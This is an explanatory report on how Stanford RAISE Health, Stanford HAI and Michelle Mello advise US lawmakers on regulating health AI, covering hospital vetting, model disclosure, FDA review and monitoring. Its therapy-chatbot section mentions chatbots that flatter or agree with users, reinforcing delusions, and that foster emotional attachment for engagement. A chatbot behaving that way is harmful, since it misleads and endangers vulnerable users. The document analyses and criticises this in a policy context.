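# Stanford RAISE Health, Stanford HAI and the Regulation of Health AI

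## The Stanford groups and how they reach lawmakers

RAISE Health (Responsible AI for Safe and Equitable Health) is a Stanford University initiative that promotes the responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI) in medical research, education and patient care. Stanford Medicine, which comprises the medical school and the adult and children's hospital systems, runs it jointly with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), a research institute that also works on policy. Scholars connected with HAI regularly advise the US government on regulating AI in health care. The most visible is Michelle Mello, a professor of law and of health policy. She and her colleagues have testified to Congress, written policy briefs, answered federal agencies' requests for comment and held closed workshops with policymakers.

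### RAISE Health

RAISE Health began on June 14, 2023, led by Lloyd Minor, dean of the School of Medicine, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and co-director of HAI. According to Stanford HAI's announcement (2023), they aimed to establish a "go-to platform" for responsible AI in health and medicine, define a framework of ethical standards and safeguards, and bring experts and decision makers together regularly. Stanford Medicine's *Cautiously optimistic*, a set of short forecasts by the initiative's leaders, names four more professors as co-leaders, including the physician and bioengineer Russ Altman and the radiologist Curtis Langlotz.

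Most of the visible activity since then has served the third aim. Nearly 4,000 people attended the first symposium on May 14, 2024, according to Stanford University's *Inaugural RAISE Health symposium tackles AI's role in medicine* (2024). One speaker, the Stanford data scientist Nigam Shah, estimated that it would cost $138 billion if each of 123 residency and fellowship programs rigorously tested and deployed a single AI model at every Stanford site. He concluded that health systems would need partners to do this at scale. Shared testing comes up repeatedly in the Stanford policy proposals for the same reason. A year later, the symposium was one of six events in a Health AI Week under RAISE Health's name, and by June 2026 the week had eight symposia.

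RAISE Health also funds research through a seed grant program it set up in 2024. Armitage (2025), in *RAISE Health inaugural seed grant recipients announced*, reported five awards of up to $100,000 each. One team planned to study a tool that finds calcium in the heart's arteries on chest scans taken for other reasons. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the tool, and the researchers wanted to try it on people screened for lung cancer and examine the legal and ethical questions of treating those it flags. The other projects, as RAISE Health describes them, were an AI curriculum for clinicians, a generator of synthetic test cases for medical AI, a replacement for a 1987 index of coexisting illnesses, and a study of trust in AI among marginalized and multilingual communities. A new round opened on November 2, 2026. The call, in Stanford HAI's *RAISE Health Seed Grants*,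 again offers five grants of up to $100,000 and invites work on legal implications.

On its website, RAISE Health describes its work as providing resources, defining ethical standards and convening people, and it takes no position there on any bill or proposed rule. Its leaders have spoken about policy as individuals. Minor wrote in 2023 that the field would soon need "informed and consistent policies", and Li wanted trusted bodies to evaluate AI much as the FDA evaluates medicines, but neither named a law they wanted Congress to pass. When Altman (2025) testified to a Senate committee in *AI's Potential to Deliver Better Patient Care and Accelerate Drug Discovery*, a footnote identified him as a faculty lead of RAISE Health, but he told the senators he was there in his personal capacity. In *Facilitating Responsible Governance of Healthcare AI Tools*, Mello (2024) gave the Senate a list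 of affiliations that includes HAI but not RAISE Health. The policy positions therefore belong to the scholars who sign them. HAI publishes and promotes that work, and RAISE Health mostly provides a setting for discussion.

### The Steering Committee and its workshops

HAI's health care policy work centers on the Healthcare AI Policy Steering Committee (the Steering Committee), which Mello chairs. Stanford HAI's *Healthcare AI Policy* lists 22 members, including physicians, computer scientists, ethicists, health policy professors, HAI policy staff and a few graduate students. Altman and Langlotz are also members, so the Steering Committee and RAISE Health share people as well as a parent institute. The Steering Committee's stated purpose is to develop "tangible recommendations for policymakers".

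Every year it holds a closed workshop during Health AI Week. The May 2024 workshop covered gaps in federal policy on software that supports clinical decisions, AI tools that health systems use across their organizations, and applications that patients use. The June 2025 workshop covered payment policy, insurance decisions and patient trust. Armitage (2025) reports in *Stanford Health AI week convenes experts in AI, biomedicine, education, pediatrics* that participants also debated what human review of AI means in health care. The June 2026 workshop covered AI for therapy and emotional support.

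More than 50 people attended the 2024 workshop, according to Stanford HAI's *Healthcare AI Policy Steering Committee*. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. In an informal poll, fewer than one in ten thought that minor changes to existing regulation would be enough. Because the hosts chose the guests, the poll does not represent the views of hospitals, developers or patients in general.

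### Four routes to government

Testimony lets scholars speak directly to the lawmakers who would write the law. Mello testified before the Senate Finance Committee in February 2024 and before a House health subcommittee on September 3, 2025 (Stanford Health Policy, *Mello Addresses US House Panel on Advancing AI in Health Care*). Both times she asked for federal requirements on how hospitals vet AI. Her testimony also enters the permanent public record, though slowly. The official print of the 2024 hearing, the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), is dated two years after the hearing. But committees choose their witnesses and subjects, and they don't have to act on what they hear. Altman was one of five witnesses at a hearing that also covered workers, children and families. ACTE (2025), an association for career and technical education, lists the other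 witnesses, who included a think-tank fellow and the president of a hospitality workers' union local.

Researchers can publish a policy brief without an invitation, choosing its subject and timing, and can condense a long paper into something a legislative aide will finish. Mello and three colleagues did this in early 2026, when they followed a January research article on insurers' use of AI with a February brief proposing ways to govern it. The drawback is that nobody in government has to read a brief or respond to it.

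Agency filings go to the officials who draft the rules. When a US agency proposes a binding regulation, it must generally take public comments and respond to the significant ones, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. The FDA has asked for much of its input on AI before that stage. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper, which contains 26 questions, is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA (2026) took comments until October 19, and on that day HAI published a response by 16 scholars, 14 of them members of the Steering Committee. *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments with widely varying advice.

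Scholars can also use a filing to raise a problem that an agency's question did not single out. In 2025 the FDA asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in real-world use. A group from Stanford and two other universities replied with Stanford HAI's *Response to FDA's Request for Comment on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), which made six recommendations about chatbots that people use as therapists. These included a trusted outside evaluator for such products and a duty on companies to designate the ones they design for therapy.

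Workshops, unlike the other routes, let policymakers test an idea or admit a doubt without having their names attached to it, but outsiders get only the hosts' summary. Organizations other than Stanford also have this kind of access. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a business federation's filing on the same FDA paper, draws on a roundtable the Chamber held that July for more than fifty leaders. Guests included staff from the FDA and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, and oversees Medicaid, the joint federal and state program for people with low incomes.

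Stanford scholars also raise subjects well beyond hospital care. Altman spent much of his October 2025 testimony on drug discovery. He asked Congress for wider sharing of clinical data with privacy protections, public computing power for academic and government laboratories, more expertise at the FDA to judge drugs that companies develop with AI, and workforce training. He also said that more than half of clinical AI systems were trained on data from patients in just three states, New York, Massachusetts and California.

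Carole Federico, Artem Trotsyuk, Altman and two other Stanford professors took a more restrictive approach in *Stronger Regulation of AI in Biomedicine*, published in the journal *Science Translational Medicine* in 2023. According to Stanford HAI's *Urgent Call for AI to "Do No Harm" in Biomedicine* (2023), they matched each principle of a White House "AI Bill of Rights", which had no legal force, with a precedent for enforcing it, such as the 1986 framework under which three federal agencies coordinate the regulation of biotechnology. They also proposed special review of federal grants for biomedical AI and limits on acceptable risk that could rule out some research entirely.

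### Who controls what

Congress writes the statutes, sets the budgets and decides what each agency may regulate. An agency that goes further than its statute allows can lose in court. Mello warned senators in 2024 that judges increasingly want clear authorization from Congress before they let an agency act on matters of vast economic and social significance, and that AI is one. She therefore asked for explicit grants of authority, even where an agency might claim to have the power already.

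The FDA controls which medical devices companies may sell, and some software counts as a device. Most devices that need its review reach the market through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and either the same technology or a different technology that raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the technology is different, the manufacturer must also provide data showing that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly, usually with clinical trials. A company with a novel device of low or moderate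 risk and no predicate can request De Novo classification.

More than three-quarters of the AI tools that the FDA has cleared are for medical imaging, according to Altman. The agency mainly regulates products and their makers, not the practice of medicine, so it has little control over how a hospital fits a tool into a nurse's shift or whether anyone watches for errors afterward. Mello (2025), in *Michelle M. Mello's Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee*, said the FDA's statute gives the agency too little authority in some areas and burdens developers with an antiquated framework in others.

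CMS has power over hospitals because it pays them. To receive Medicare money, a hospital must meet the agency's Conditions of Participation, and CMS relies on the Joint Commission, an independent nonprofit, to inspect many facilities and certify that they comply. CMS could add a condition about AI, and hospitals would have a strong financial reason to obey. CMS also decides what Medicare pays for, which affects whether a hospital can afford an AI tool and its upkeep. It also sets rules for Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers provide.

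States license doctors and hospitals and regulate much of private insurance. They can also relax their own rules. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford HAI's summary of an article by Mello, the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company as long as it follows a contract that includes safety and privacy terms.

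An injured patient may sue a doctor or hospital for negligence, or the manufacturer for a defective product, in state court, where the judge applies mostly state law. A verdict binds only the parties, but the prospect of one influences what hospitals buy and the terms they demand from vendors. Federal law can block some of these claims under the doctrine of preemption.

### Human review and its limits

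Rules and hospital policies on AI often depend on a "human in the loop", a person who reviews an AI output before it takes effect. Stanford Hospital tried this with patients' messages. A language model drafted the reply, and the clinician decided what to send. Clinicians who helped develop the system said in 2024 that it lightened their workload, although the drafts were imperfect.

The safeguard works only if the reviewer catches the imperfect ones. Mello told the Senate that people are prone to automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on computerized advice and miss its errors. Stanford University's *9 big ideas from Stanford Health AI week* (2026) reports that Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, made the same point at the 2026 RAISE Health Symposium. Wachter argued that a doctor who has seen a model get 25 cases right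 in a row will not look hard at the next one, so the review gives "false reassurance". By this reasoning, a better model can weaken human review because reviewers pay less attention as errors become rarer.

Supporters of human review also usually assume that a doctor and an AI system together do better than either alone. Armitage reports that speakers at the 2025 Health AI Week doubted this, citing Stanford studies in which AI outperformed physicians on some diagnostic and reasoning tasks. If that holds in ordinary practice, a reviewer may sometimes overrule a correct answer. Mello's proposed remedy in 2024 was for regulators to look beyond the algorithm to the working conditions around it, including how much time and information a doctor or nurse will realistically have to judge whether an output is right for the patient.

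## Rules for hospitals that use AI and companies that sell it

Mello's main proposal is for the federal government to require hospitals to check AI tools before using them and monitor them afterward. She presented it to the Senate Finance Committee on February 8, 2024, drawing on her work with a group that evaluates AI tools proposed for Stanford's hospitals and clinics.

Mello told the senators that this work had taught the group three lessons. Most health care organizations did not yet have a robust review process, and all needed help. Reviewers who look only at the algorithm will miss problems in how doctors and nurses use it. The government should set standards for organizations as well as for tools, she said, because a tool's success depends on the organization that runs it. She compared this to road safety, where design standards for cars prevent some accidents but a country also needs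 safe roads, licensed drivers and traffic rules.

She advised Congress against writing detailed standards into a statute. Nobody knew what the best standards would be in two years, she argued, and a law that fixed them too early could become irrelevant or slow innovation without making patients safer. She asked Congress instead to:

- require health care organizations to have a robust process, including ethical review, for deciding whether a planned use of AI meets certain standards;
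- fund a network of assurance labs, shared facilities that would develop standards by consensus and help poorer organizations evaluate tools;
- require developers to disclose whatever a consensus body, such as an assurance lab, considers essential for judging a tool's safety and ethics;
- work with CMS on clearer guidance about algorithms in Medicare Advantage coverage decisions;
- give CMS, the FDA and the Department of Veterans Affairs clear authority to adopt and enforce standards for all types of health care AI.

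### How the requirement would work

The standards would come from experts meeting outside government. Mello pointed to the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a collaborative that then had 1,400 members, and to a plan for assurance labs that Nigam Shah and others had just published. CMS would then add a Condition of Participation requiring hospitals to vet any AI tool that affects patient care before deploying it and to have a plan for monitoring it. The Joint Commission would check compliance with it when inspecting for the existing conditions.

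Inspectors would check that the hospital has a working process, and the hospital would judge each tool. If the hospital had no data scientists, an assurance lab could run technical tests for it, such as a check for bias. But the hospital would still have to study how the tool fits into its staff's work, which an outside lab can't observe.

Mello's model is the Common Rule, the federal regulations on research with human subjects. An institution that does federally funded research must have a review board examine each study the rule covers before the study begins. The local board applies criteria that the government sets. Mello credits the rule with making institutions invest in ethical review.

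Her proposal borrows that structure but not all of its safeguards. The Common Rule requires a board to include at least one member from outside the institution, bars members with a conflicting interest from reviewing a study, and prevents executives from approving research the board has rejected. In her testimony, she does not ask for the same independence for the people who review AI tools.

### Stanford's review process

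At Stanford, reviewers advise the executives, who make the decisions. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024), which Mello co-wrote, describes a three-stage assessment of whether AI models are "fair, useful and reliable". In the first stage, data scientists simulate how much good the tool would do given the staff available to act on its output, and analysts project its costs and income. Ethicists also interview developers, clinicians and patient representatives about issues such as who is responsible if the tool fails and what patients should be told.

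A committee of hospital and medical school leaders meets monthly to read the reports and recommend which tools should advance. The second stage covers technical installation and the choice of a budget owner and a clinical champion. In the third, the team plans a "silent" trial, in which the model runs but staff do not see its output, and then a live one. The team also decides how often to check the model afterward and when to update or retire it.

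The paper reports the first six assessments:

| Proposed use | Patients affected per year | Financial projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for narrowed leg arteries | about 1,400 | Sustainable | Advanced |
| Documentation and billing codes for inpatients | about 35,000 | Sustainable | Advanced |
| Measuring calcium in heart arteries from CT scans | about 5,800 | Sustainable | Had not advanced |
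| Spotting a severe type of heart attack in the emergency department | about 150 | Needs outside support | Had not advanced |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | about 700 | Needs outside support | Had not advanced |
| Identifying sepsis acquired in the hospital | about 2,700 | Needs outside support | Had not advanced |

Callahan and colleagues give financial reasons for the last three. The cancer tool, for example, required full-time nurses to contact a fairly small group of patients. Ethical concerns did not block the documentation tool, although reviewers warned that it could increase billing and so raise patients' own costs. Mello later told the House that her team's recommendations usually lead to better monitoring and training rather than halting deployment.

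She described the ethical review as a "small investment of effort" and said other organizations could copy it. The full process is harder to copy. Stanford's data science team had enough staff for one assessment a month and relied on the hospital's finance department for data. The estimated cost of integrating a single model into clinical work was more than $200,000. Developing the ethical method further also required outside funding, a $1 million award reported in Stanford FSI's *Stanford Team Wins PCORI Funding Award to Build Ethical Assessment Process*. Stanford itself piloted the tool that drafts replies to patients' messages after only the ethical part of the review.

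### What developers would disclose

A hospital can't vet a tool well if the seller doesn't disclose its weaknesses. In her written testimony to the House, *Supportive Structures for Healthcare AI Innovation and Adoption*, Mello (2025) asked Congress to make developers document and disclose key facts about design and performance. The usual format is a model card, a short standard document stating how a system was built, how it performed in tests and where it is known to fail. CHAI has worked on a design for one. Mello argued that a hospital should not have to know enough about AI to work out which questions to ask.

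Her example was the ambient scribe, a tool that listens to a visit, transcribes it and drafts a note for the medical record. Hospitals usually tell clinicians to check the draft but not what to look for, and they buy scribes because their clinicians are short of time. A developer might disclose that its tool does worse when a visit covers more than two health problems, when a third person joins the conversation or when the patient has an Indian accent. The hospital could then train clinicians to read those notes closely, and could study whether they catch the errors.

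A disclosure law only works if someone has measured the errors, so it would need to require testing as well as publication. According to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), research on deploying AI scribes has focused on efficiency and clinicians' experience. One trial it cites covered 8,527 patient visits and measured documentation time and burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate or complete.

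### What monitoring involves

Mello told the House that hospitals often "monitor" a tool only by checking that the software is on. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which developers had planned for surveillance after deployment for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA.

The HAI policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a method for monitoring AI in radiology. Hospitals cannot inspect the model or training data behind most commercial products, so the method requires only the product's answer. Five other models with different designs check the same brain scan for bleeding, and software counts how many agree with the product. If all five agree, the radiologist can be more confident in the result.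 If few or none do, the radiologist gets a warning and reads the scan in the conventional way.

The underlying study, *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025), tested this monitor on 2,919 scans using an FDA-cleared product. The product was wrong on 592 of them. In 454 of those cases, at least one of the monitor's five models disagreed with the product, though one disagreement was not enough to trigger a warning. In the other 138, nearly a quarter of the errors, all five models made the same mistake as the product, so the monitor gave no sign of a problem.

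Whether warnings are worth the interruption depends on how common bleeds are. Where 5% of patients have one, many of the product's positive results are false. Correcting those the monitor flags would raise accuracy on positive results by 38% in relative terms, with false alarms in 0.14% of cases. For negative results there, accuracy would rise by 0.41%, with false alarms in 1.4% of cases. At a prevalence of 30%, warnings about negative results would be worthwhile, raising accuracy by 3.4% with false alarms in 1.1% of cases. These gains assume the radiologist corrects every error the monitor flags. A hospital would also need different settings for its emergency department and its outpatient clinic.

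The method also requires new labeled training data for each use, and in the study its performance differed by patients' gender, age and race. Fang and colleagues conclude that individual hospitals can't handle all the monitoring themselves. They suggest requiring vendors to enable monitoring as a condition of deployment, with a professional body such as the American College of Radiology overseeing it through accreditation. Mello gives hospitals more of the responsibility. Fang and colleagues' approach is more practical for a small hospital, but it would add to vendors' costs. The law firm ArentFox Schiff argues in *Beyond the Algorithm* that regulating AI products throughout their life already raises barriers to entry and concentrates the market.

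### From guardrails to trust

In 2024, Mello had mostly presented rules as guardrails against harm. In her House testimony in September 2025, she said that the main problem in the US market was low uptake of AI, and that a major cause was a "foundational trust deficit". She argued that rules would give doctors and patients the confidence to use the tools. She still wanted mandatory governance for insurers as well as hospitals, along with developer disclosure and wider FDA authority. But she no longer asked for money for assurance labs, and instead requested federal support for independent research on how AI performs in practice.

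Another of Mello's main requests was for Medicare and Medicaid to help cover the cost of adopting and monitoring AI tools. Some tools bring in revenue, such as one that lets a radiologist read and bill for more scans in a day. Many others don't, because staff spend part of the time saved on checking the output, and hospitals are reluctant to fill the rest with more patients. In Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026), Christopher Sharp, Stanford Health Care's chief medical information officer, gave a similar account of its AI scribes, saying the hospital uses them to improve doctors' visits with patients rather than to add more visits.

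Companies also want payment reform, on terms that favor them. At the 2024 hearing, Peter Shen of the manufacturer Siemens Healthineers asked senators for a separate Medicare payment lasting five years, based on cost data from manufacturers. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and researcher at Berkeley, told them that government programs should pay for AI according to the value it generates. A payment based on a manufacturer's costs rewards use of the tool whether or not patients benefit.

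### Do hospitals vet their tools?

Mello told the House that most health care organizations and insurers do "little vetting" of AI before using it. National survey data do not fully support this for hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal report, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic records in 2024. Among those, 82% said they had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias, while 79% did some monitoring after deployment. For all or most models, the shares were 71% for accuracy, 57% for bias and 58% for monitoring.

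These are hospitals' own reports, and only about half of those invited responded. For each kind of check, between 15% and 21% of users did not know whether their hospital did it. The survey also could not establish how thorough the checks were, and its questions on evaluation covered predictive models, not scribes or chatbots. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) acknowledges that the depth of evaluation varies. Mello's milder 2024 claim that most organizations lacked *robust* processes fits this evidence better than her later claim.

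### Does distrust explain low uptake?

Most of the evidence for a trust deficit comes from opinion surveys. Mello cited findings that 60% of US adults would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI and that only a third trust health care organizations to use it responsibly. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, cites a finding that 73.1% of clinicians saw lack of trust, lack of transparency or bias as critical barriers.

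But the pattern of adoption suggests that money and software matter at least as much as distrust. Chang and colleagues found predictive AI in 86% of hospitals that belong to a larger system and 37% of independent ones. They found it in 90% of hospitals that use the leading vendor's record system and 50% of the rest. It's hard to see why distrust would differ so much between these groups. Stanford's own committee held tools back mainly because of cost. Mello's case for payment reform also implies that the cost of running a tool would lead some hospitals to decline it even if they trusted it.

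More than 80% of physicians now use AI in professional settings, according to a Joint Commission statement in the trade magazine 24x7, so uptake is not low everywhere. Her claim holds up better for specialized clinical tools. Senator Robert Menendez said at the 2024 hearing that Medicare paid for fewer than 20 AI medical services, and that most of them had fewer than 1,000 claims nationally in 2023.

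### Objections

Mark Sendak, who co-leads Health AI Partnership, a network of health systems, told the senators that guardrails help only the few organizations "already on the AI adoption highway". He said most hospitals lack the staff, money and technology to use them. He wanted federal investment in infrastructure and technical help, and cited the 62 regional centers that Congress had funded to help small providers adopt electronic records.

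Mello largely agreed. In written answers printed by the Senate Finance Committee, she said it was unrealistic to expect small rural hospitals to develop much AI expertise soon, even with financial help. She said larger organizations should do the technical evaluation, and Congress could subsidize adoption through grants, tax credits or higher payments. She also opposed surcharges on patients' bills. This is a good answer if Congress provides the money. Under a mandate without it, a small hospital would have to choose between paying for reviews and giving up AI. In her House testimony, Mello also no longer asked for the labs that were supposed to do the evaluations.

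Another question is who would write the standards. By September 2025, CHAI had grown to nearly 3,000 member organizations, including technology companies with products to sell. Stanford has an interest too, as Callahan and colleagues said they hoped to offer their services as part of the assurance lab network. The publicly funded research that Mello proposed would be a partial safeguard, because it could expose a standard that was too weak. Obermeyer made a more direct demand, that independent parties test algorithms on data the developer had never used.

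Mandates have also lost political support. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had called for standards in health care. Mello's emphasis on adoption suits a government that wants AI to spread, but it also weakens the case for legal requirements, because a voluntary seal of approval might reassure buyers just as well. She responds that most organizations will not take on the work and expense of governance unless the law requires it.

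### What has happened since

The private part of Mello's plan now exists. The Joint Commission and CHAI announced a partnership in June 2025 and published guidance on September 17 that included recommendations on local validation and monitoring, according to ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*. In June 2026 CHAI released detailed playbooks and the Joint Commission launched a certification in the responsible use of AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the certification covers areas including governance, data management, bias and monitoring, but does not certify individual products. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certification.

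Certification is voluntary, so a hospital that ignores it keeps its Medicare payments. To change that, CMS would have to add the Condition of Participation that Mello proposed in 2024. Until then the program will mostly attract hospitals that already take governance seriously.

A rule that the federal health IT office completed around the start of 2024 requires developers of certified electronic record systems to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including how the tools were trained and tested. Mello's statement to the House that developers did not have to make any particular disclosures to buyers was therefore too broad. The rule covers an important part of the market, since Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used some from their record vendor, but it does not put the same duty on independent companies that sell directly to hospitals.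 In December 2025 the office proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider cut to its certification rules. Without them, a hospital would have to negotiate for the information in its contract or rely on what the vendor chose to publish.

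## What the Food and Drug Administration should review

Hospital vetting and developer disclosure both concern tools that are already for sale. The FDA can act earlier, because a company needs its permission to sell most devices that carry real risk. Stanford scholars object that many AI tools that influence patients' care do not need this permission, and that the FDA requires so much evidence for some of the others that companies leave out useful functions.

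### A device law from 1976

According to Stanford HAI's *Pathways to Governing AI Technologies in Healthcare* (2024), a summary of the Steering Committee's May 2024 workshop, much of the trouble comes from the age of the law. The FDA's authority over devices dates from 1976, when lawmakers had hardware in mind. One participant compared regulators to people driving a 1976 Chevy Impala on 2024 roads. AI software depends on its training data, and someone has to keep checking its performance after it is sold.

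The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a device, and Congress has excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. Whether a product is excluded depends partly on whether it supports a health professional's judgment rather than replacing or directing it, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation. A program that suggests a drug and shows the guideline behind the suggestion could therefore avoid FDA review. But doctors may not check the basis for a recommendation even when they can, for the reasons Mello gave when she warned of automation bias.

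The law firm Arnold & Porter reports in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA has since updated its guidance on this software and that the guidance still includes both questions. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI uses similar ideas but does not change the policy on decision support.

The law can also require too much evidence, as it does for a tool that reads chest X-rays. The developer must submit evidence for each thing the tool diagnoses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool recognizes 200 abnormalities and the developer needs 100 confirmed examples of each. A hospital archive will quickly supply 100 X-rays that show fluid around the lungs. For an abnormality that appears once in 2,000 X-rays, the developer would have to search about 200,000 and pay radiologists to confirm the findings.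 Doing this for dozens of rare abnormalities could cost more than including them would earn. The developer would then do better to seek clearance for a few common abnormalities and switch off the rest. Workshop participants said that US patients can end up with downgraded products for this reason.

The requirement helps expose weaknesses that an average over 200 abnormalities would hide. For example, a model that reliably finds fluid may be poor at finding a small collapsed lung. Developers also have the least data on rare abnormalities, so a lighter process would still need some way to catch errors in detecting them.

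### Proposals from 2024 and 2025

The 55 people at the workshop included policymakers, scientists, clinicians, developers and patient advocates. For products like the X-ray tool, they suggested using public-private partnerships to help manage the burden of evidence, possibly with more emphasis on surveillance after a product reaches the market. The FDA might, for instance, clear the tool on its common findings and a sample of rare ones, then require the company to track the others in use. Curtis Langlotz, who led the day's discussion, said in Stanford HAI's *How Can We Better Regulate Health AI?* (2024) that the officials present seemed receptive to this shift. The shift would depend on monitoring that few developers or hospitals now do well.

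Participants also wanted companies to share details of their test data and results during the clearance process. By then the FDA had cleared close to 900 devices that used AI, but hospitals were slow to adopt them because they had little information to guide a purchase. Langlotz said that radiologists could choose from more than 600 cleared algorithms sold by over 100 companies, and that these algorithms don't generalize well to new populations. He wanted buyers to have something like the table in a clinical trial report that describes the trial's patients.

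Some participants asked for finer risk categories. The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high), and puts the vast majority of AI devices in Class II. That class can include both software that measures a blood vessel for a person to review later and software that sorts mammograms so that some never reach a human reader. If the sorting software misses a cancer, the error could go unnoticed until the cancer has grown.

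The group disagreed about human review. Some considered it necessary for safety, while others feared that it would burden doctors and make them feel less accountable for decisions. A few suggested a compromise modeled on laboratory testing, in which a physician oversees the machine, staff check its quality regularly, and a person looks only at results outside the expected range.

Stanford HAI reports that in informal polls, 55% of respondents favored substantial changes to existing regulation and 37% favored a new framework. Most thought AI could work without a human in the loop if other safeguards were in place. For tools that patients use directly, participants were split over whether to regulate AI like a device or like a medical professional, and 56% of those polled on health AI favored regulating it like a professional.

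These polls show that a well-informed group, including some policymakers, was dissatisfied with the current system, but they are weak evidence for any particular replacement. If all 55 people answered, 56% is 31 of them, and the result would have reversed if four had changed their minds. Someone who chose "like a professional" might also have meant a licensing exam, a duty of care to patients or a state board with power to discipline.

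Only Congress can change the FDA's statute. A month after Mello asked the House for wider FDA authority, she and Nigam Shah were among more than 50 experts who wrote *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, the report of a summit held by the medical journal JAMA. They argued that nobody measures the health effects of many AI tools, partly because the tools fall outside FDA oversight. They proposed closer cooperation between developers, regulators and health systems, better evaluation methods, a nationally representative data infrastructure, and incentives to use all of these. To regulate the X-ray tool well, the FDA would need both the added power over companies that Mello requested and the better evidence that the summit's proposals would give regulators and hospitals.

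### Therapy chatbots

The FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI devices by November 2025, when its advisers met to discuss mental health. None was for a mental health condition, according to *The AI Chatbot Is In*, an article by the law firm Hyman, Phelps & McNamara. But when Stanford researchers surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 US adults, 24% said they had used a large language model for mental health. Stanford HAI (2025) cites this figure in the December 2025 filing to the FDA on therapy chatbots.

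The legal definition of a medical device depends on what a product is *intended* to do. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that, for the November meeting, the agency defined digital mental health devices as products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. A company can therefore stay outside device law by calling its chatbot a "wellness" product or adding a disclaimer that it doesn't give medical advice, even if many users treat it as a therapist.

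The filing made six recommendations:

- **Develop better benchmarks with clinicians.** Existing tests miss important behavior, such as stigmatizing people with mental illness or losing track of a long conversation.
- **Give researchers access to the version that users see.** Researchers usually test models through a programming interface, but the public product may have a memory, a chosen personality and frequent updates that change its behavior.
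- **Require companies to report evaluations and safety protocols.** The filing praises a California law under which companies must report each year on how their companion chatbots handle suicide risk, but asks for standard formats and access for researchers.
- **Designate a trusted outside evaluator.** One model is the federal program in which companies submit face recognition software for tests of accuracy and demographic bias.
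- **Make companies designate products for therapy.** A separate version could have stricter safeguards, and regulators would know which products to oversee.
- **Design chatbots to avoid sycophancy and parasocial relationships.** Sycophancy is a tendency to flatter or agree with the user, which can reinforce delusions. In a parasocial relationship, the user becomes emotionally attached to something that can't return the feeling.

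The proposal for designated therapy products would do the most to close the legal gap, but people in distress could keep using the ordinary version. The filing's signatories expect this and want regulation to reduce the resulting harm. Their proposals on access and reporting could also apply to general chatbots, so they would help these users more. The FDA may not be able to impose those duties on products that aren't devices, so Congress or the states would probably have to act.

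The June 2026 workshop found the same problem with state laws. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* (2026), which Mello co-wrote, reports that states had introduced more than 140 bills on the subject, while pending federal bills focused narrowly on minors. A state that bans therapists from using AI in treatment may push patients toward general chatbots that no clinician supervises. Participants thought lawmakers needed clearer definitions before they could write rules that suit a therapy program, a companion bot and a therapist's note-taking software.

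Participants also lacked evidence. Companies hold most of the real conversations, and outside researchers have no good way to obtain them, so they can't establish how often sycophancy harms people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for whom constant reassurance can reinforce the illness. Testing a single conversation also reveals little about months of use. Participants still broadly agreed on some immediate steps, including crisis procedures, data protection and parental controls. Those steps would not change what the workshop summary describes as perhaps the least examined problem, a business model that rewards companies for keeping users engaged.

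### The FDA's discussion paper

In a paper on August 18, 2026, the FDA set out possible answers to some of these problems for devices that use generative AI, but it proposed no rules. The paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, also leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

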